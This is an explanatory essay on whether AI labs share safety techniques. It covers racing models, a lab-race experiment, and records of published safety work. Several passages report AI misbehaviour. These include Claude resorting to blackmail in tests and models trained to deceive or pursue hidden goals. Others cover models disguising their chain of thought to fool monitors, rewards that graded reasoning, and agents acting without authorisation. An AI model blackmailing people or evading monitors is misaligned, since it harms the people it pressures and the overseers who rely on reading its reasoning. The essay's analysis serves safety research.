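A leading lab might also share technology in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models such a deal between two states, though its logic could apply to companies. The leader keeps sharing its older discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to do research that could lead to a much more powerful "transformative" AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't making weapons.

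In the model, research produces useful discoveries at random and sometimes causes an accident that harms both sides. Any discovery may be the transformative one, which ends the race and rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Under the pact, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, and accidents are less frequent because only the leader does research. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently.

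The pact may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, since it has a good chance of winning. If it is three behind, the leader sees little threat and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. With a gap of two, both prefer the pact. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning would keep researching, but not so valuable that the leader refuses to share them. When ordinary discoveries are worth less, any large enough gap prevents a race. The laggard either gives up by itself or accepts a pact that the leader offers mainly to avoid accidents, which would harm both.

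Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. In the example, the loser of the race loses four times as much in each period as the winner gains. If the loss were only as large as the gain, no size of gap would make the pact possible, because the leader would have too little to fear from a race to give something up to avoid it.

In some cases, a pact to share technology holds where paying the laggard to stop would not. If the leader only pays, its advantage keeps growing until it no longer needs to pay. The laggard expects this, so it returns to the race while it still has a chance. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to race stays credible. The pact can also survive some secrecy. For some parameter values in the model, the laggard gains nothing by researching in secret, because secret research costs money and may cause an accident that reveals it. If the laggard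 can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can instead hand over discoveries one at a time, on fixed dates.

Stafford and Trager's real example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They report that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. But civilian help was one of several incentives, and some countries also relied on an ally's weapons for protection. Some studies find that countries given civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

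This pact would be harder for two AI labs to use than for two states. An agreement that one company will stop competing in a line of research could break antitrust law. The pact would also be of little use to labs that are equally advanced, because the model assumes that all discoveries come in a single order. Two labs at the same point in that order know the same things, so neither has an older discovery to give the other in exchange for stopping.

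## The case that AI labs will withhold safety techniques, or that sharing them raises risk

Alder has good reason to give Birch a safety technique only if the technique will make Birch safer and Alder will lose few customers by sharing it. Sceptics doubt both conditions. Some argue that safety techniques make models more useful, so labs will guard them like other know-how. Others argue that a borrowed safeguard lets a rival develop AI faster, which can cancel the gain in safety. A separate worry is that labs do too little safety research, however much of it they share.

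### Techniques that sell

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main techniques behind modern chatbots, began as safety research. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worked on it to make AI systems do what people want, which is also what customers pay for. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI published the method several months before it released ChatGPT. A lab that made the same discovery today would have more reason to withhold it, because it would have much more revenue to protect.

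Scalable oversight has a similar double use. It means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check, such as a very long program. A lab needs this to catch a model that cheats, but if it can tell good work from bad, it can also train its model to do better work. The lab may therefore not want to publish its method.

Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against catastrophes than against everyday failures. A bank wants a model that won't leak account details, but it gains almost nothing by choosing the lab that is slightly less likely to cause a global disaster, because the disaster would hurt the bank whichever lab it had paid. A bank that cared about everyone else's safety should prefer a lab that shared its safety techniques with rivals, since sharing would reduce the danger more. A lab therefore has a commercial reason to withhold a safety technique mainly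 when the technique also prevents everyday failures.

Many safety techniques probably benefit both a lab's customers and the rest of the world. If an AI agent uses a company's computers for tasks that nobody authorised, the company pays for the computing time. The same behaviour may also be an early sign of a model that could escape its developer's control. Customers would value a technique that stops it, so labs could keep some important safety work private for commercial reasons.

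### Other reasons to hoard safety work

A lab might hold back safety work even if customers would never notice it. If it expects regulators to require a safeguard, it may keep its version private in the hope that rivals will have to withdraw their products when the rule takes effect. It may also delay publishing a striking result until the public cares more about AI safety. Both plans could fail, because a rival may find the same thing first and a reputation for safety takes years to build.

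Bad publicity is a more immediate deterrent. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in tests, and had sometimes tried to contact the authorities about users' wrongdoing. Some press coverage treated this as a fault unique to Claude. Some readers thought Anthropic wanted its model to report people, although the company had called the behaviour concerning in its report. A rival that found similar behaviour but didn't disclose it would have avoided this bad publicity.

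Accounts from inside the labs give some support to the claim that labs withhold safety techniques. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said that it had become harder to get approval to publish, especially for work that described a problem without offering a solution. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Researchers at Anthropic described a freer policy, under which teams weigh the value of a paper against the effort of writing it.

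None of these accounts describes a safety technique that a lab kept secret to protect its sales. The DeepMind embargo covered generative AI research in general. Much unpublished safety work may be too minor to be worth writing up, and some should stay private because it would show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. Staff also talk to friends at other labs, so an unpublished result may still reach a rival.

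Firmer evidence comes from self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) studied why companies keep crash data to themselves, and found that some treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But a self-driving car company can't operate until it has shown its cars are safe, so safety knowledge helps it reach the market. AI labs can usually release a language model without passing such a test. The comparison suggests labs would guard safety techniques more closely if regulators began to require proof of safety before release.

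### Too little research to share

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety technique would cost $300 million to develop and would save each of five labs $100 million in expected accident losses. It would be worth $500 million to the five together, but a lab that paid for it alone would lose $200 million, so no lab would develop it. A promise to share every result would not help, because there would be no result to share. For the technique to be developed, the labs would have to split the cost, or the developer would have to charge the others.

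In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds a related problem between an AI company and its business customers. He models one AI provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the provider's chatbot to answer their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the loss. More safety training makes such accidents rarer. The provider can pay for training that helps every agency, or each agency can train its own version on data that better suit its business.

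The agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the combined profit of the provider and all the agencies. Lower accident costs work like the blade trick, so an agency that reduces them gains partly by taking sales from its rivals. With two agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's equations imply that an agency gains a third more from lowering its accident costs than the industry as a whole does. The calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to the agencies' customers, so it doesn't show that agencies invest too much in safety for society as a whole.

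The provider may invest too little because it bargains with each agency over its fee and gets only part of the benefit. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agency pays a flat subscription, the provider gets half. In one such case, where the provider's general training data are only moderately useful for the agencies' own tasks and the agencies also invest, the equations imply that the provider buys a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. A legal minimum for the provider's safety work would help in this case, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

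Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes, and because it has only one provider, it can't show whether labs would share techniques with each other. If several providers competed, a safer AI model might win agencies from a rival, so each provider would have more reason to invest in safety and less reason to share the results.

### When a safeguard makes a rival faster

A driver with better brakes may drive faster. To see when this could make sharing dangerous, suppose that Birch develops AI at a speed *s* between 0 and 1, where 1 is as fast as it can go. The speed earns Birch 0.02*s*. The probability of an accident is *rs*²/2, where *r* measures how dangerous Birch's methods are, and an accident would cost Birch 1. (These figures are also invented, and only their relative sizes matter.) Birch chooses *s* to maximise

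0.02s − rs²/2.

It speeds up until a little more speed would add as much expected loss as profit, which happens at *s* = 0.02/*r*.

If *r* is 0.1, Birch chooses a speed of 0.2 and the probability of an accident is 0.002. If Alder shares a technique that halves *r* to 0.05, Birch doubles its speed to 0.4, and the probability of an accident doubles to 0.004. Birch is better off because its profit minus its expected loss also doubles, but everyone else an accident would hurt, including Alder, is worse off. So Alder should keep the technique to itself even if it would lose no customers by sharing.

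The result is different if speed is worth ten times as much, so that Birch earns 0.2*s*. Birch would then like to go faster than 1 but can't, with or without the technique, so halving *r* leaves its speed unchanged and halves the probability of an accident.

| Profit from speed | *r* | Speed chosen | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02*s* | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 0.02*s* | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
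| 0.2*s* | 0.10 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 0.2*s* | 0.05 | 1 | 0.025 |

The effect of sharing therefore depends on whether rivals are already racing as fast as they can. With these figures, the technique lowers the risk if Birch earns more than about 0.07*s* from speed, and raises it if Birch earns less. A safeguard can do more good in a fierce race than in a relaxed one, although the fierce race is more dangerous with or without it.

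The illustration also assumes that each increase in speed is worth as much as the one before. If each increase is instead worth less than the one before, so that Birch earns 0.02*s* − 0.05*s*², halving *r* raises its speed only from 0.1 to 0.133, and the probability of an accident falls by a ninth. A borrowed safeguard nearly always gives a lab a reason to go faster if it can, but it does not always make the lab more dangerous.

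It is hard to tell how close real labs are to their top speed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Their answers suggest that labs are going faster than their leaders would like, but a lab with better safeguards might still be able to go even faster.

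### How much speed gives back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of this effect in a model of three labs racing from the first AI that can do a machine-learning engineer's job to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three.

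Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, but all of the advantage it gains. In the model, a lab accepts another month of delay if this lowers the hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the race, by more than

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here the number of labs, *N*, is 3, and the monthly discount rate, *r* (not the danger measure in the previous example), is 0.0025. The strength of a month's lead in the contest, κ, is 0.075, and the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, π, is 0.5. With these values, a lab delays only if a month's wait lowers the hazard by at least about 0.083. Three labs acting together would delay for any reduction above 0.0025. The racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the probability is 6%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,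 a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrative inputs.

If all three labs adopted a safety technique, the effect would be much like making their safety research more productive. If that research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise the share of computing power they use for capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the probability would fall only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

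In this model, sharing leads labs to race faster but still makes them safer overall. The estimate may be too favourable because the model requires each lab to keep spending 5% of its computing power on safety, while a real lab could respond to a rival's technique by doing less safety research of its own.

The kind of technique also matters. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises at a steady speed *g*. If either firm goes above the threshold, both face a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying at the threshold as it rises.

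In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. When firms react only to their current positions, the outcome depends on λ as follows.

| Hazard above the threshold | Outcome in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | The firms race, and can't keep to a safe pace permanently |
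| Between the two limits | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | They can pace, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3. If safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), the limits are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If a shared method speeds up safety research until *g* is 0.9, the limits drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms can keep to a safe pace because they have little to gain by racing when safety advances almost as fast as they can.

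Now suppose *g* stays at 0.8, so the limits are 0.2 and 0.4, and a shared technique cuts λ from 0.5 to 0.15 by making AI above the threshold less dangerous. Firms that could have kept to a safe pace now race, and if they race forever, a disaster is certain to happen eventually. In this model, a technique that helps safety research keep up with capabilities is good to share, but one that only makes recklessness less dangerous may be better kept private. Real techniques may do both, and the model gives no way to measure how much they do of each.

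*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, considers how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. According to the University of Chicago's summary, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter, and the risk of disaster rises. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would harm them even if they stayed out of the race.

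In some markets, particularly those with few firms, giving developers more resources makes the race safer because they put some of the extra into safety. Sharing a technique could have the same effect, since it would free resources at the lab that receives it, but the summary doesn't cover that case.

The working paper also finds that if one firm credibly commits to slower and safer development, its rivals should slow down too. But in Gan's model, when one of three equal labs slows down a little, the others slow down only if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without winning it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A lab that gives away a safety technique and promises to use it carefully therefore can't count on its rivals to follow.

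### Whether it helps to know a rival's progress

Sharing a safety technique can reveal how far a lab has got. If Alder offers Birch a way to control AI agents that work alone for months, Birch may guess that Alder has such agents. The racing models differ on whether labs are safer when they know how far their rivals have got.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of these models, suggests that teams are safer when they know less. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. The teams' enmity, *e*, measures how much each minds losing, from 0, where a team is happy for another to win, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

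When everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to move fast enough to keep the second team from trying to overtake it. It therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't adjust its caution to how close the race is. The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for two teams.

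| What the teams know | High enmity (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities are always safest in this model. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners affects speed more than capability does, as in the right-hand column. The result gives labs a reason to hide how capable they are, but a weaker reason to hide safety techniques. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could reduce enmity, and less enmity always means less risk in their model. A technique that made precautions slow teams down less should also help, since teams would gain less by skipping them.

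Each team in that model makes one choice and can't react to the others. Information looks more useful when firms can react. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new models for a fixed time before deploying them. At moderate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. A longer delay gives a firm that breaks the arrangement more time to build a lead before its rival finds out. Birch's slowness to notice cheating similarly made it harder for the mower makers to trade know-how.

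*Racing to Ruin* describes two firms that increase the danger for both as they advance, until one or both stop for good. Each would like to stop if the other does. But each may doubt that its rival would ever stop, because it can't be sure the rival is rational and learns only after a delay that the rival has stopped.

If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and the probability that they do falls roughly a hundredfold when the odds that the rival is rational improve tenfold.

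At moderate levels of trust, learning sooner whether the other firm has stopped can at first make things worse. Suppose Alder expects Birch to stop today. Alder could stop too, or keep going until it has confirmed that Birch has stopped. Waiting is dangerous if confirmation takes years but fairly safe if it takes a few weeks, so when news becomes somewhat faster, both firms may be tempted to wait, and the agreement to stop at once breaks down. If news becomes faster still, Alder can stop first and count on a rational Birch to see this and follow almost immediately.

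In *Import AI 468*, part of his AI research newsletter, Jack Clark reads the paper as a case for making labs share information about their progress and for tools to check what they report. That fits the paper's results when trust is high or checking is very fast, but a modest improvement in checking could make an early stop harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that, in its model, verification of AI research slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one firm may try to break away.

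In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all work at the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The model therefore oddly implies that sharing safety advances makes labs race faster, while sharing capability advances slows them down. The slowdown is weaker if labs also do secret research or delay publication, since a lab with a new finding keeps its head start until it publishes. Both are likely while there is a prize to win. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

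These disagreements come mostly from different assumptions about what labs learn and how they can respond. A leader may cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it can safely slow down if it learns that the rival has done so. A safety technique is least likely to encourage racing if a lab can share it without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

### The race as a game between people

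In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified race online and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

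Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the race. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose unsafe development, and half that for a player who chose it half the time. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The findings about the state of the race are weaker evidence because they come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

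The clearest of these is that players copied unsafe behaviour. When two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, the odds of that player switching to unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development.

The evidence that players became more reckless when they fell behind is less consistent. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% in one version of the analysis and 27% in another. The first estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the second was not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, each step behind lowered the odds of another unsafe choice by about 16% in the first version.

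The experiment's rules may also explain some of this. A player who was well behind could choose unsafe development at little risk, because a loser never suffered a setback. A real lab that was behind could still cause an accident that hurt its rivals as well as itself. In the experiment, one player's setback did not hurt the others, and players had no safety technique to share.

The comparison between risk levels is a little more informative about sharing, since a borrowed safeguard would also lower the maximum risk. Players whose maximum risk was 60% did not choose unsafe development noticeably more often than those who faced 90%, so they behaved more like the Birch that is already racing as fast as it can than the one that speeds up. Unsafe choices seemed more common when the maximum was 10%, but the difference was not statistically significant after the first round.

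## What labs share about safety methods

A lab may share a safety technique by releasing anything from a paper to the weights of a working filter, so counting papers gives only a rough idea of how much labs share.

### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. It covers papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there, and sorts each into the category that fits best. It also considers what a company might gain from each kind of research.

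| Topic | Papers | What a company might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful models |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Skilled recruits, and perhaps ideas for better models |
| Robustness (good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Customers in high-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence of safety for regulators and the public |
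| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Little, since limits on it could make AI agents less useful |
| Six other topics | 8 | Varies |

The topic with the clearest commercial value has the most papers, but labs could still be hoarding safety work that sells, because the count leaves out unpublished research. A company that finished 100 projects on human feedback and published 31 would look more open by this count than one that finished a single project on deception and published it.

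Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to do more work on "model organisms", models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can test safeguards on them. They had found one such paper. In 2025 Anthropic published another, in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers to identify the goal. One paper doesn't refute the forecast, but their analysis deliberately left out the values of the people who run and work for these companies. Those values may lead them to do research that brings in no money.

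### What came out in 2025 and 2026

The table below covers eight releases. A dash in the last column means there is no specific public evidence that another lab uses the technique. This is weak evidence that no other lab uses it, because labs seldom disclose whose methods they have borrowed.

| Technique | Published | Kept back | Use by another lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a written constitution (Anthropic) | Method in 2022, current constitution in 2026 | Training data, Claude's weights | DeepSeek reported using the method for its V3 model |
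| Constitutional Classifiers, which block dangerous questions and answers (Anthropic, 2025) | Paper | The working classifiers | – |
| Petri, which tests models in invented conversations (Anthropic, 2025) | Code | Nothing obvious | – |
| Automated alignment researchers (Anthropic, 2026) | Report, code | Claude's weights, the usual alignment training data | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts text by rules the user writes (OpenAI, 2025) | Weights, report | The internal model it is based on | – |
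| CoT-Control, which tests whether models can disguise their reasoning (OpenAI and three universities, 2026) | Paper, code, test tasks | Weights of OpenAI's own tested models | – |
| Scores for how readable and complete a model's reasoning is (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Paper, grading prompt | Gemini's weights | – |
| LlamaFirewall, which protects AI agents from hidden instructions (Meta, 2025) | Paper, code, weights of a small classifier | Nothing obvious | – |

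Labs are most open with tools for testing models. They share less about the safeguards in their own products, though OpenAI and Meta have both published filters that other companies can run.

Anthropic had more commercial reason to withhold its work on automated alignment researchers than to withhold a tool like Petri, because the work could make safety training much cheaper. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip and used the model's score to choose its next attempt.

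Anthropic reported that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. On deception they closed 85% on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and luck somewhat inflated the agents' score because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' methods may also have made the corrected models worse at following instructions. Their scores fell for all ten faults, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance.

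In a further trial, a weaker Claude model worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic called this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. If it was counting examples, the usual procedure takes more than 30 million. A rival learns that a more efficient method may exist and can try the published code, but it doesn't get the training data behind the released model's score.

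Publishing the code may also bring Anthropic some income, because the agents run on Claude and a company that uses the code unchanged would pay about $4 an hour in fees for each agent. The fees are small, though, as five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. Anthropic also supported Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), who released the code for *A3*, an earlier agent for correcting safety faults.

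### The joint paper on models' reasoning

In July 2025, researchers from rival labs jointly advised AI developers on a safety method. Reasoning models such as o1 write out their steps in text called a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that a second AI system can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Of the paper's 41 authors, 23 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, though they wrote as individuals and not for their employers.

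The method works because information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones as the model processes each word. To feed a result from a late layer back into an early one, the model has to write the result down and read it again. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text, and models usually write it in ordinary language because they learned from human writing. On easier tasks, a model can reason without writing anything down, so harmless-looking text is weak evidence that its reasoning was harmless.

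Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could easily lose this view of a model's reasoning. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to leave out its bad intentions. New designs that reason in numbers instead of words might leave nothing to read. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers find ways to measure how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning, and consider the results when deciding what to train and release. They also recommended publishing the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

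Following this advice reveals little that would help a competitor. The paper takes no position on whether labs should show the reasoning to users, because public complaints might push labs to train the reasoning to look harmless. A lab can therefore follow every recommendation and still hide the reasoning from rivals who want to train their own models on it. A lab that keeps to readable text could lose customers, but only if a design with unreadable reasoning turns out to work better.

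### Whether labs followed the advice

OpenAI has followed much of it. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI started reporting in March 2026 how often a model can obey instructions about what to write in its chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. OpenAI wants a low score because it worries that a model able to reshape its reasoning could fool a monitor. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that, both during training and before release, it tests how well monitors can detect misbehaviour.

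Google DeepMind researchers proposed two easy-to-use measures of a model's written reasoning in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). The first is legibility, or whether a person can follow the reasoning, and the second is coverage, or whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. The researchers published the grading prompt, so anyone with access to a capable model can use it to apply the measures. Outsiders can see such tests and scores, but they will find it much harder to learn whether a poor score has ever changed a lab's decision.

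Labs have also had trouble hiding a model's reasoning from the system that assigns rewards in training. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, described Anthropic's errors in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The reward system could see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 had an earlier, smaller one too. Redwood Research guessed that a process to catch most such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. It added that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting the reasoning had not been a top priority.

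In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had made the same mistake with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had a policy against grading the reasoning, but discovered the breaches only when it built an automated system to look for them. Well-informed outsiders had been unable to tell whether OpenAI was following its policy.

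These errors don't quite go against the joint paper, which allows that a developer might knowingly give up a little readability for a large gain in safety. OpenAI's policy also grew out of its own earlier research, so the paper probably didn't cause it. The paper seems to have spread a practice that OpenAI had already begun.

### Why a lab might not publish

A lab may keep a safety result private to protect its sales, to avoid helping attackers, to save the effort of writing it up, or because the result was weak. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies, because in each case they see no paper.

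OpenAI's disclosure contains a clear case of commercial secrecy. The grader that saw the reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks in the affected training. OpenAI argued that this probably did no serious damage, partly because its measure of how well monitors could read the reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood reviewed a draft and mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, but pointed out that even slight pressure on a small part of the training might teach a model to stop mentioning rare bad motives if the total amount of training was huge.

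To rule this out, a reader would need to know how much training OpenAI had done. Redwood Research reported that OpenAI left the figure out because it was commercially sensitive, although it added answers to Redwood's other main questions. Outsiders needed this fact about how OpenAI builds models to check a claim about safety. Labs may therefore share a safety technique but withhold the evidence that it works.

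Fear of attackers is most plausible as a reason for withholding robustness research, which Delaney and colleagues thought especially likely to go unpublished. An attacker with a copy of Anthropic's classifiers could try thousands of wordings in private until one got through. But the classifiers may also be worth money, so either motive could explain keeping them private. A lab that fears only attackers can still share the details privately with rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, while one that fears its rivals will not. Outsiders rarely see these exchanges, so they can seldom tell which motive a lab has.

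The effort of writing up safety methods is becoming a weaker reason for not sharing them. OpenAI runs a blog for "informal updates" on alignment, which also carries more formal work such as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's automated researchers must each write a short paper on their method before they see any results. Chen and colleagues pooled 1,601 of these papers. Somebody still has to check such papers before anyone relies on them, but a lab that uses agents like these can no longer give writing time as its main reason for not publishing.

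This rule also helps with weak results, since a failed method leaves the same written record as a successful one. Outside reviewers can help too, and OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026. One of the four, Apollo Research, will publish its findings on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Readers of those reports should be able to tell whether OpenAI withheld a trade secret or an embarrassing result, which ordinary safety research doesn't guarantee.

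Expert opinion doesn't settle which methods are safe to publish. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed 92 experts, of whom 51 replied, about 50 practices labs might adopt. Of those who replied, 98% agreed that labs should test models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit them. Agreement with these practices doesn't show support for publishing the methods behind them. An audit procedure reveals little about how to build a model, but an alignment technique may improve a rival's product, and a capability test may show a rival which useful but dangerous abilities are achievable.

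### What rivals have used

Labs have most clearly adopted each other's safety techniques when those techniques also make models more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback together in 2017, and Meta later trained its Llama 2-Chat models on more than 1.4 million human comparisons. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had used Anthropic's constitutional method on V3 for questions whose answers are hard to check automatically. DeepSeek borrowed the method at least partly to build a better product, so a rival's use of such a technique doesn't prove that the rival has become safer.

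Anthropic's automated researchers also relied on other companies' work. They trained models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, which was possible only because those companies had published the weights. One entry in the agents' shared notes cites a post by Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer. In 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy, the model learned from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that Chen and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper by Google researchers.

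This is good evidence that published methods reach rivals' researchers, but it doesn't show that Anthropic trains its commercial models the same way. Jerry Wei, the lead author of the Google paper, had also since moved to Anthropic, so the company could have learned the method from him even if Google had kept it private.

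## What labs share about evaluations

A lab can share an evaluation by releasing the test, publishing the results or letting outsiders examine its models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in mid-2025, but most of the newer arrangements give independent evaluators, rather than rivals, access to a lab's models.

### Why a test is an odd thing to share

Alder's rig for measuring how far a mower throws stones becomes useless if Birch designs its mowers to beat it. If the rig catches stones on only one side, for example, Birch can guard that side and leave the other open. A developer can spoil an AI test in the same way by training its model on the questions. If the training removes bad behaviour only in the situations the test covers, the model gets a perfect score but stays almost as dangerous everywhere else. Developers can train on test questions by accident, because they collect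 training text from the web, where published tests end up.

A lab can partly avoid the problem by releasing a tool that invents new situations each time, as Anthropic did with Petri. A rival could still train its model to produce answers that the tool's grader scores highly, so a lab that wants trustworthy scores has reason to keep some tests private. Alder has a different reason for hiding the blade trick, which is to keep Birch from using it. A lab could want trustworthy scores even if it didn't compete with anyone.

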